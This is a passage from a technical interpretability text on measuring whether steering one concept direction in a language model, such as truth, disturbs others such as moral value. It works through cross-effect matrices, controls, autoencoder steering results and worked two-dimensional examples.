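The model's answers are closest to what an engineer cares about, but they also depend on other things, such as whether the model follows the requested format or declines to answer. If the answers change but the probe's output does not, the intervention may have changed how the model responds without changing its representation of moral value, or the probe may have missed a change in that representation.

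### The cross-effect matrix

The results for several concepts form a matrix with one row for each direction steered and one column for each reading. The numbers below are invented changes in log-odds.

| Direction steered | Reading of truth | Reading of moral value | Reading of tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Moral value | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Tense | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 |

The diagonal shows whether each intervention worked. If steering truth had not changed the reading of truth, we could not infer anything about separability from the small effect on moral value.

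Mueller and colleagues summarize such a matrix with selectivity and a matching score called independence. If S(i, j) is the effect of steering concept i on the reading of concept j, then

selectivity of direction i = |S(i, i)| / Σ |S(i, j)|

independence of concept i = |S(i, i)| / Σ |S(j, i)|

where both sums leave out concept i itself. Selectivity compares numbers along a row, and independence compares them down a column. The truth direction has a selectivity of 3 / 0.6 = 5, and the moral-value direction only 2 / 2 = 1. Moral value has an independence of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5, so few other interventions disturb it, even though steering it disturbs other concepts.

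In this matrix, moral value affects truth more than truth affects moral value. If J is the matrix that describes how the layers in between transform a small change, s a writing direction and r a reading direction at the later layer, the two cross-effects are

effect of truth on moral value = r_moral · J s_truth

effect of moral value on truth = r_truth · J s_moral

These formulas contain different vectors, so their results can differ. Suppose J leaves vectors unchanged, the writing directions for truth and moral value are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the reading directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Steering truth doesn't change the reading of moral value, but steering moral value raises the reading of truth by 1. The cosine between the two writing directions is 0.71 in either order, so it cannot reveal this asymmetry.

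The order of the model's computations can also cause asymmetry. If a model computes whether an accusation is true before it computes a judgment of the accused, steering truth may change the judgment without the reverse happening. Information flows only forward through the layers, so an intervention at layer 20 can't affect a reading at layer 15. A fair comparison requires steering both concepts at the same layer and reading both at the same later layer.

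### Random directions as controls

A cross-effect of 0.5 may be no larger than the effect of steering the activations in a random direction. The usual control is to steer along many random directions of the same length as the truth direction and record the spread of their effects on moral value.

Using random directions of the same length can be too weak a control, because later layers may respond much more to a concept direction than to a random one. The concept direction would then disrupt everything more, including moral value. A second control uses random directions that disrupt the model's output as much as the concept direction does. One measure of disruption is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the intervention, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more.

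Suppose moving along the truth direction changes moral value by 0.6 and produces a divergence of 0.2. Random directions of the same length change moral value with a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts 0.6 six standard deviations from zero, but they produce a divergence of only 0.02. For small interventions, divergence grows with the square of the length, so the random vectors must be about 3.2 (√10) times as long to produce the same divergence. Their effects on moral value then have a standard deviation of about 0.32, which puts 0.6 less than two standard deviations from zero.

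If a cross-effect exceeds the first baseline but not the second, the truth direction affects moral value, but perhaps only because it affects most things. An engineer would still want to know this, since the remedy might be a smaller shift along the same direction rather than a better direction.

### Four concepts in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Mueller and colleagues used four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They generated sentences from a grammar that fixed all four labels. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They could also make two labels occur together more often, and in the main experiments they varied how strongly science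 correlated with positive sentiment.

They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, two small open models. Before any intervention, they measured how well the features matched the concepts. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the best feature for each concept:

MCC = (1/n) Σ corr(f_j, z_j)

Here z_j is the label for concept j, f_j is the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with it in the training data, and n is the number of concepts. For a concept with several values, such as domain, the correlation is the average of the correlations for each value. An MCC of 1 means that each concept has a single feature that tracks it perfectly.

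They also used four scores from a framework called DCI-ES. Two of these start from a table of importances, R(i, j), which records how much feature i helps a classifier predict concept j. The disentanglement of feature i is

D_i = 1 + Σ R(i, j) log R(i, j)

where the importances in each row sum to 1 and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. A feature that helps with only one concept scores 1, and one that helps equally with all of them scores 0. With two concepts and importances of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.53. Completeness applies the same formula down the columns.

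| Score | High when | Result for the autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | each feature predicts only one concept | high |
| Completeness | a single feature carries each concept | low |
| Informativeness | a classifier can recover the concepts from the features | high |
| Explicitness | a simple classifier is enough | high |

The MCC was well below 1 because completeness was low: most features tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. Adding more features to a classifier generally stopped helping much after about ten. Linear probes, which learn from the labels, had a higher MCC than the autoencoders until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached 0.9.

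Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. They thought any failure would come from too little effect on the target. They then set the best feature for each concept value to five times its maximum activation in the training data, and measured the change in log-odds with probes at the last layer. The table gives the mean selectivity, with the best single feature in brackets.

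| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

(ReLU autoencoders use any number of features for an activation, Top-K autoencoders keep only the k strongest, and sparse shift autoencoders learn from differences between pairs of activations.)

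Steering raised the log-odds of the target concepts, but it also changed many others. A mean selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects together were about four times as large as the intended effect. This total covers seven to nine readings, because the four concepts have eleven values between them and only the steered concept's values are left out. The average side effect was therefore roughly half the size of the intended effect. At the best mean selectivity, 0.84, it was roughly a seventh. Mean independence was also low, at 0.23 to 0.76.

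A strong correlation in the training data did not consistently reduce selectivity. With the Top-K autoencoders, selectivity fell in Pythia-70M but rose in Gemma-2-2B.

One explanation for the side effects is that the feature that detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. Mueller and colleagues tested this by choosing features for their estimated effect on a last-layer probe. These features had much larger effects but were slightly less selective, so the choice of features does not seem to be the main problem.

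The large dose might explain the side effect. Five times the maximum activation is far outside the normal range, and the table of selectivity scores covers only that dose. The table also includes no random directions, so we can't tell how much of the side effect an equally strong push in a random direction would have produced. Still, the study is good evidence that high correlational scores do not guarantee selective steering, even for simple concepts in artificially clean data.

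### Additive effects without selectivity

Mueller and colleagues tested whether steering effects add up by steering two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. The sum of the separate effects explained 98 to 100 percent of the variance in the joint effect in every case they report, including those with a correlation of 0.9 in the training data.

Effects can be additive and still unselective because additivity only requires the later layers to respond linearly. In that case, steering a units along s_A and b units along s_B changes a reading by

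r · J(a s_A + b s_B) = a (r · J s_A) + b (r · J s_B)

This holds for any two vectors, even identical ones. Additivity therefore tests whether the model responds linearly, while selectivity depends on which vectors the researcher chose.

Near-perfect additivity may be almost automatic for the sparse shift autoencoders, because Mueller and colleagues trained both these and the probes on the last layer, leaving few or no nonlinear steps between the intervention and the reading. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, which they trained on a middle layer, but R² still depends mostly on the largest effects. If one feature changes a concept's log-odds by 10 and another by 0.5, an interaction of 0.5 would hardly lower R², although it could double or cancel the smaller effect.

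If the effects in the invented matrix are additive and proportional to the dose, an engineer can cancel the 0.5 by which truth raises moral value by subtracting a quarter of a unit of the moral-value direction. This reduces the increase in truth from 3 to 2.75, but it also changes the reading of tense from 0.1 to −0.15.

### Representational independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, define a stricter kind of separability. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer in a chosen set,

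cos(x, u) = cos(x without v, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x without u, v)

where "x without v" is the activation in a run where the researcher ablates v at every layer. In other words, ablating either direction leaves the model's expression of the other unchanged throughout the network. They found that orthogonal directions can fail this test.

The definition covers influence both ways and includes nonlinear effects that build up over several layers. However, it only concerns ablation, so two directions could satisfy it and still affect each other under steering. It also measures expression by cosine, which depends on the length of the whole activation. For example, if x = (3, 4), u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), ablating v leaves the projection of x onto u at 3 but raises the cosine from 0.6 to 1, because the activation is now shorter. In thousands of dimensions, a single direction usually accounts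 for a small share of the length, so the distortion is slight. Reporting projections as well as cosines would reveal any distortion.

### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc although both points are in it. The same can happen when a researcher copies the truth value from one sentence's activations into another's and leaves everything else unchanged.

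Grant and colleagues found such departures in real models for three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between two inputs. They call a departure harmless if it does not affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive or changes behaviour in ways the experiment does not measure.

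Whether a departure from the model's normal processing matters depends on the claim. An engineer who only wants a steering vector to change factual answers without changing moral ratings may not care how it works, as long as it keeps working on new prompts. But the departure is a serious problem for a researcher who claims that the model itself represents truth and moral value separately.

Results from Ahmad and colleagues show why moderate doses are more informative. In four models with seven to nine billion parameters, they changed one or two neurons that carried just over half of the signal for "true" or "false". The contributions of most later components they studied changed almost in proportion to the dose between λ = 1 and λ = −1, but levelled off beyond that range. A cross-effect measured at a very large dose may therefore be a poor guide to the effect at small doses.

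### Dormant pathways

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described a further problem with learned subspaces. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second entry is always 0, but later layers would make the model output "true" if it rose to 1. Neither entry carries information about whether the statement is true from the input to the output.

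Swapping the component along (1, 1) between a true and a false statement changes the false statement's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "true". Because the statements differ in the ignored entry, the swap pushes the dormant entry to a value it never normally takes. A researcher could easily conclude that (1, 1) is the model's truth direction.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with a known answer by planting extra pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt, so an intervention that depended on them was using the wrong mechanism. The tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" and choosing a verb form that agreed with its subject.

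The most affected method was distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the answer when swapped. In the pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal ranges, 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In the verb task, the share ranged from under 1 percent to 76 percent. Even when Liu and Chen prevented the method from using the directions that really carried gender, it still changed 8 to 26 percent of the answers, mostly through the planted pathways.

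Measuring the changed activation's distance from normal ones did not detect these false successes. In the pronoun task, the false successes were closer to normal activations than the real ones were. A better test restricts later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. This test separated false from real successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, but did much worse in most cases where each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

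In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. For differences of means, the figure was at most 0.2 percent. These models could still contain pathways of the harder kind, since this check detected at most 2.6 percent of the planted pathways of that kind.

I would therefore trust a difference of means more than a direction trained to change truth without changing moral value. The training could find an unusual way to satisfy both goals, and the directions would then look separable even if the model's own representations of the two concepts overlap. Liu and Chen had some success with penalizing unusual activity in later layers, which in GPT-2 cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent. The penalty did not fix the problem when the search was barred from the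 real gender directions.

### Ablations with hidden effects

Ablating a direction can have a small effect even if the model normally uses that direction. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer (a layer that moves information between token positions), another attention layer partly compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes similar changes in neurons near the output.

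Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are active all along. They describe the contribution of a later component to the true-or-false answer as

E(λ) = own + γ λ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the neurons they changed. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes those neurons in normal operation. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score for the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 2. Setting λ to 0 removes both, so the score falls by 3 even though the neuron contributed 5. No backup has switched on, and the counterweight has merely stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there.

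Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects at two others reasonably well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights visibly promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood.

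A model may also contain a second copy of a concept that ablation does not remove. If ablating the truth direction leaves the model's judgments of truth intact, then unchanged moral judgments are not evidence that the two directions are separable. The diagonal of the matrix, which shows how each intervention affects its own concept, therefore matters for ablation as well as steering.

Ablation can also fail where steering works. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes autoencoders trained on a tiny artificial network whose true features were known. The network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along the same line. An autoencoder feature that activates only for positive values can respond to one member of a pair but not the other. When only the other member is present, ablating the autoencoder feature changes nothing because its value is already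 zero. Yet moving activations along the feature's vector, with the right sign, still controls the other member. Bal found five pairs with this pattern.

In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 features that matched by cosine had no effect when ablated, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. A small test in GPT-2 found one such case among seven matches. We can't tell from these results how common the problem is in large models, but running both ablation and steering is a precaution that takes little extra work.

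### Training features to overlap less

Instead of looking for separable directions in an existing model, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to create them. They retrained an autoencoder with 65,536 features for the middle of Gemma 2 2B and added a penalty to its training loss:

loss = reconstruction error + λ Σ (f_j · f_k)²

The sum runs over pairs of feature vectors, and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then held these vectors fixed while fine-tuning the language model on mathematics problems, with all its computation passing through the autoencoder.

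With so many features in only 2,304 dimensions, the lowest possible average squared cosine is almost the same as the average for random vectors, so the penalty can remove only the overlap above that level.

Miller and colleagues also prove that low overlap limits the error an intervention causes in the output. The proof assumes that the model reads and writes each feature along the same vector. If the reading and writing directions differ, perpendicular feature vectors do not guarantee this limit.

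The main test used twelve features for male first names and 30 word problems. Each trial replaced the feature for the name in the problem with the feature for another name, giving 3,960 combinations. A perfectly isolated intervention would change the name in the model's solution and nothing else.

| Penalty | Overlap with the original solution's wording | Difference in the features used |
|---|---|---|
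| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The right name appeared in 62.2 percent of solutions without the penalty and 74.9 percent with the strictest one, while accuracy on the mathematics did not change significantly. The intervention therefore succeeded more often, but it did not necessarily have fewer side effects. The two measures in the table track side effects more closely, and both got worse at the weaker penalties and improved only slightly at the strictest.

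Unchanged accuracy is also weak evidence of isolation here because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the name in a word problem has no bearing on the answer. Truth and moral value would be a harder test, since moral judgments about people often depend on beliefs about what they did. Because the method retrains the language model, success would not show that the two concepts were separable in the original model.

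## Why the tests give different answers

Two researchers can correctly test the same pair of concepts and reach opposite conclusions about whether the concepts are separable. A model with two-dimensional activations can show how this happens, and it is small enough to run every test by hand.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations vary with only two concepts:

x = t a_T + m a_M, with a_T = (1, 0) and a_M = (0.6, 0.8)

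The number t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and m is 1 for good acts and −1 for bad ones. All four combinations are equally common, so t and m are independent. The writing directions are a_T and a_M, and the exact reading directions are

r_T = (1, −0.75) and r_M = (0, 1.25)

because r_T · x = t and r_M · x = m for every activation. For a true statement about a good act, x is (1.6, 0.8), and both products equal 1.

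The table gives the test results for this model, and for two changes to the setup described below.

| Test | Balanced sentences | Correlated sentences | Later layer adds 0.4t | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the differences of means | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Cosine of the probes' weights | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Whitened cosine of the differences of means | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
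| Truth probe's accuracy on moral labels | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Change in the moral reading when steering raises truth by 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With balanced sentences, the writing directions have a cosine of 0.6, but steering along a_T has no effect on the moral reading because r_M · a_T = 0. Writing directions can overlap this much without interfering, provided the later layers read along r_T and r_M.

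The reading directions have a cosine of −0.6 because each has to cancel the other concept, as the classifier of brain signals had to cancel the heartbeat. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that the weights must change whenever the unwanted signal changes direction. If a_M rotated, the truth probe would therefore rotate too, even if the model still wrote truth along the same direction, a_T.

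Steering with a probe's weights, or reading with a steering direction, can make two concepts appear to interfere. Steering along the probe's weights (1, −0.75) raises the truth reading by 1.56 but also lowers the moral reading by 0.94. Projecting activations onto a_T to read truth gives t + 0.6m, which ranks good acts above bad ones with an AUROC of 0.75.

Ablation has the same problem. Removing the projection onto a_T preserves the moral reading but changes the truth reading to −0.6m instead of zero. Removing the projection onto r_T sets the truth reading to zero but changes the moral reading to m + 0.6t. We can set the truth reading to zero and preserve the moral reading by using both directions, measuring t with r_T and subtracting t a_T. With balanced data, the LEACE formula does exactly this.

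### Whitening by the activation covariance

Whitening the activations gives yet another answer. The whitened cosine is

cos(u, v) = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v / √((uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u)(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, here with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). (The causal inner product of Park and colleagues uses the covariance of the unembedding vectors instead.) For a_T and a_M the result is 0.

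This zero comes from the choice of sentences. For two differences of means from the same dataset, the whitened cosine equals the correlation between the scores of the best linear probes for the two concepts. Both probes are perfect here, so it equals the correlation between the labels, which is zero. Any two writing directions that are not parallel would have given the same result on these sentences. Real activations also vary for other reasons, so the probes' scores can correlate more or less than the labels do, and only that difference could be evidence about the model.

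Even uncorrelated projections can depend on each other. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses points spread evenly over a unit sphere to prove that projections onto perpendicular directions need not be independent. If a point's projection onto one axis is close to 1, its projection onto every perpendicular axis must be close to 0.

### Correlated sentences

Now suppose that t and m agree in 75 percent of the sentences, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. The model stays the same. Since t changes by 2 between false and true statements, half the difference of means is the effect of one unit:

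d_T = a_T + 0.5 a_M = (1.3, 0.4)

d_M = a_M + 0.5 a_T = (1.1, 0.8)

The cosine between these vectors is 0.95, and their whitened cosine is 0.5, which again equals the label correlation. Steering along d_T now raises the moral reading half as much as the truth reading. The truth probe keeps its exact weights only because nothing else varies in this example. With noise in the activations, it would also use moral value, like the earlier truth probe trained on correlated sentences. Besides balancing the sentences, researchers can fit the activations to both labels at once, which recovers a_T and a_M.

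In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced this kind of correlation on purpose. For ten concepts from a steering benchmark, they took about 90 percent of the training examples from one cluster of topics. The steering vector, a class average minus the average over all classes, had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Its score for expressing the concept in fluent, relevant text, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

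A contaminated direction can still steer well when the contamination doesn't affect the outcome being measured. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, extracted a direction for grammatical number from sentences in which 95 percent of plural subjects and 5 percent of singular subjects had a relative clause, such as "that the father visits". Used as a probe, the difference-of-means direction was 93.3 percent accurate on new sentences with the same correlation, 50.0 percent on balanced sentences, and 6.0 percent on sentences with the correlation reversed. A probe that detected relative clauses and ignored number would score about 95, 50 and 5 percent.

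On the reversed sentences, however, intervening along this direction made the wrong verb form more likely than the right one in three of the four combinations of model and layer, compared with none on sentences with the original correlation. The direction probably contains both clause structure and number. Structure dominates when we project activations onto the direction, but number matters more for the choice between "is" and "are".

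Karlekar and colleagues instead fitted one direction that simple and complex sentences share, plus a separate correction for each type. In layer 10 of GPT-2, the shared direction was 84.5 percent accurate on the reversed sentences. They included the corrections because a model may represent the same concept differently in different contexts, so a direction can fail to transfer even when the data is good.

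### Later computation

Suppose instead that a later layer adds 0.4t to the moral reading, as it might if the model represented truth as good. Nothing changes at the original layer, so the cosines and the probes' accuracy stay the same. But steering truth by one unit now raises the later moral reading by 0.4, while steering moral value still has no effect on truth.

A new probe can miss this effect even when it changes the model's answers. If the later layer still carries truth separately, a probe trained there to predict m can learn to subtract the 0.4t, and it will then show no cross-effect. But if the model's answers use m + 0.4t, they will still change when t changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between the concepts a model represents and those it relies on. For example, a model that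 screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it.

With both changes, the cross-effect is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and a researcher cannot tell from this total how much each change contributed. The two effects would cancel if the later layer subtracted 0.5t, so steering along the contaminated direction d_T would leave the moral reading unchanged. A researcher would then conclude that truth and moral value were separable, even though steering along the correct direction a_T would lower the moral reading by 0.5.

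Additivity doesn't help to identify the cause, since every step in the example is linear.

### Orthogonalized persona vectors

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* tested whether overlap between steering vectors causes the side effects, using three sets of personality traits in three model families. Vectors for the Big Five traits and the Myers–Briggs types were nearly perpendicular, with an effective rank of 97 to 99 percent, while an ad hoc collection of traits had 85 percent. (Effective rank measures how evenly vectors spread over separate dimensions, and is 100 percent for perpendicular vectors of equal length.) The study then removed the remaining overlap with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its projections onto the earlier ones. This hardly changed the models' behaviour, which suggests that overlap did not cause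 the side effects.

This is unsurprising for the two sets from psychology, because they had little overlap to remove. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) provide a stronger test in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, because their Big Five vectors overlapped substantially. (In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, agreeableness had a cosine of 0.37 with openness and −0.55 with neuroticism.) They steered each trait up and down and had a language model rate the resulting text on all five traits from 1 to 5.

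| Average difference between steering up and down | Original vectors | Perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, steered trait | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, most affected other trait | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-8B, steered trait | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Ministral-8B, most affected other trait | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The side effects shrank a little but remained about as large as the intended effects. The text also became less fluent, although the fluency baseline comes from the earlier study.

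The remaining side effects could come from later computation or from the measurement. A difference of 3 is close to the maximum of 4, so the doses were strong. The rating model may also count being open and sociable as part of being less neurotic. If so, the ratings would move together even if steering changed only one trait inside the other model.

Orthogonalization can also introduce interference. In the balanced example, steering along a_M = (0.6, 0.8) doesn't affect truth. Gram–Schmidt subtracts a_M's projection onto a_T, leaving (0, 0.8). Steering along this vector still raises moral value by 1 but now lowers truth by 0.6. Bhandari and colleagues used a symmetric procedure that changes all the vectors equally. In the example, steering along either resulting vector would move the other concept a third as much as the intended one, in the opposite direction. Perpendicular vectors are the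 right choice only if the model's writing directions are perpendicular.

Forcing concept vectors apart can make them represent their concepts less well, or not at all. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that steering became substantially less effective when its vectors had to be strictly perpendicular. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) penalizes overlap when training concept directions in image models, and warns that too strong a penalty will most likely produce random perpendicular directions that no longer represent their concepts.

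Other vectors interfered even though they were almost perpendicular from the start. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two vectors had a cosine above 0.086, but steering one trait changed behaviour associated with others. The study concludes that different changes to the activations lead to the same behaviour. The perpendicular refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues studied also affected each other in later layers.

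The opposite combination also occurred in *PERSONA* (2026), where the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" overlapped, but steering along the "nervous" vector raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by only 15.4. This is just one pair of traits, but it fits the balanced example, where the writing directions overlap and the cross-effect is small or absent.

### Does cosine similarity predict cross-effects?

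In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared cosines with cross-effects across seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and accepting correction, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Raj extracted a difference of means for each behaviour at seven depths, steered along it, and measured the change in the average probability of choosing the answer that matched each of the others. With 42 ordered pairs of behaviours per model and depth, this gave 1,176 measurements. The added vector was always 20 percent as long as a typical activation at that layer.

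Raj ranked the 42 pairs by cosine and by cross-effect, separately for each model and depth. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.290. To test whether this could be chance, Raj reassigned the seven behaviour labels in all 5,040 possible ways, and no other assignment gave a correlation as high (p = 1/5,040). Ignoring the signs, Raj found a correlation of 0.042 between the sizes of the cosine and the cross-effect, which is indistinguishable from zero.

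A positive cosine between two vectors makes it somewhat more likely that steering one behaviour will increase the other, but a large cosine does not imply a large side effect. Both results are plausible if the vectors mix genuine writing directions with contamination from correlated data. Overlap between genuine writing directions doesn't help predict side effects, but contamination does, because a vector that contains part of another behaviour will tend to increase that behaviour.

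The measurements may also hide some of the relationship. Each pair of behaviours has one cosine but two cross-effects, which can differ. The cross-effects are changes in probability, and the probability of a behaviour that the model almost always or almost never chooses has little room to change. They were also small, averaging about 0.036 at 42 percent of the way through the network, where they were largest, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at other depths. The relative size of the intervention was the same at every depth, so this difference is further evidence that later computation matters.

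### Concept vectors and function vectors

The tests may also disagree because they examine different parts of the model. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations, such as "is the opposite of", in four Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt gave a few example pairs, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

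They searched in two ways for relevant attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer. To find heads that cause the right answer, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. To find heads that track the relation, they looked for outputs that were similar across prompts with the same relation, regardless of format. Summing the outputs of the top causal heads gives a function vector, and summing those of the top tracking heads gives a concept vector.

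The five highest-scoring heads from the two searches did not overlap in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the top 100 heads also differed, but 28 appeared in both lists. Only about 10 of the model's 1,024 heads would appear in both by chance, so the two sets are not completely separate.

Function vectors extracted from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those extracted from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation. Steering showed that the vectors contained more than the relation. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with translations into French, and asked it to complete "salty".

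| Vector for "opposite", by format of the source prompts | Function vector: largest increase | Concept vector: largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French answer, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Function vectors encode both the relation and the format, while concept vectors mostly encode the relation. But concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem able to strengthen a task the model is already doing but not to start one.

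Function vectors and concept vectors were also perpendicular to each other, even within the same format. If a researcher compared the concept vectors for truth and moral value but steered with the function vectors, the two tests would use different pairs of directions, and one pair could be separable even if the other was not. Opiełka and colleagues do not know whether the tracking heads feed into the causal heads or act as a backup.

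### Dose

All the cross-effects in the two-dimensional example are proportional to the dose, which is unrealistic for strong interventions. Suppose instead that the later layer adds 0.4(t − 2) to the moral reading only when t exceeds 2. Ordinary sentences never activate this term, and neither does steering a false statement from t = −1 to t = 1, so the cross-effect at that dose is zero. Steering five times as far, to t = 9, raises the moral reading by 2.8. Two researchers who each used one of these doses would disagree about separability, even with the same model, directions and reading.

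*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the intended effect, the expression of a trait, first rises with steering strength and then falls. This makes ratios of side effects to intended effects hard to compare across steering strengths, because past the peak the intended effect shrinks while the side effects continue.

Raj found that steering in either direction raised the average hallucination score for free-form answers from 1.86 to about 2.08, on a scale from 0 to 4, even though the same vectors had controlled hallucination in multiple-choice questions.

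### Limited dimensions force some interference

Some interference would remain even with perfect data and a completely linear model. Three concepts cannot all be perpendicular to one another in two dimensions, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* points out. A similar limit applies to cross-effects, even though they don't depend on an inner product.

Let B(i, j) = r_i · a_j be the change in the reading of concept i when someone steers concept j by one unit. If n concepts are all perfectly separable, B is the identity matrix, which has rank n. But B is the product of an n × d matrix of reading directions and a d × n matrix of writing directions, so its rank is at most d. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some cross-effects must be nonzero.

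We can also calculate how much interference this forces. A matrix of rank d with n ones on its diagonal has squared entries that sum to at least n²/d. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives

average squared cross-effect ≥ (n − d) / (d (n − 1))

For three concepts in two dimensions, the lower bound on the average squared cross-effect is 1/4, so a typical cross-effect is at least half the size of the intended effect. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, a typical cross-effect can be as small as 0.016 times the intended effect, which is about the cosine between two random directions.

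The limited number of dimensions therefore can't explain side effects as large as those in the personality experiments. It does rule out an intervention that leaves every other concept unchanged, and tiny effects on a million readings could add up unless later layers suppress them. The bound also allows any particular pair to be perfectly separable, as long as other pairs interfere more, so it gives no reason to expect interference between truth and moral value specifically.

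### Interpreting a pattern of results

Most patterns have more than one possible cause, and causes can cancel, so the explanations below are starting points for further tests.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine, but no cross-effect | The writing directions overlap, but later layers read the concepts separately | Keep the directions as they are, since orthogonalizing them could add interference |
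| High cosine and a cross-effect, both much smaller with balanced sentences | Correlated data contaminated the directions | Use the directions from the balanced sentences |
| Low cosine, but a clear cross-effect | Later layers combine the concepts, or the dose is too strong | Reduce the dose and track the effect from layer to layer |
| Negative cosine between probes' weights, positive cosine between differences of means | Each probe is cancelling the other concept | Steer with the differences of means |
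| Whitened cosine equal to the label correlation | The result reflects the sentences and not the model | Measure cross-effects instead |
| A probe reads the concept well, but steering along its weights does little | The weights are a poor writing direction, or the model doesn't use what the probe reads | Steer with a difference of means from balanced sentences |
| Truth affects moral value, but not the reverse | The model uses truth when it computes moral value | Steer both at the same layer, then repeat at other layers |
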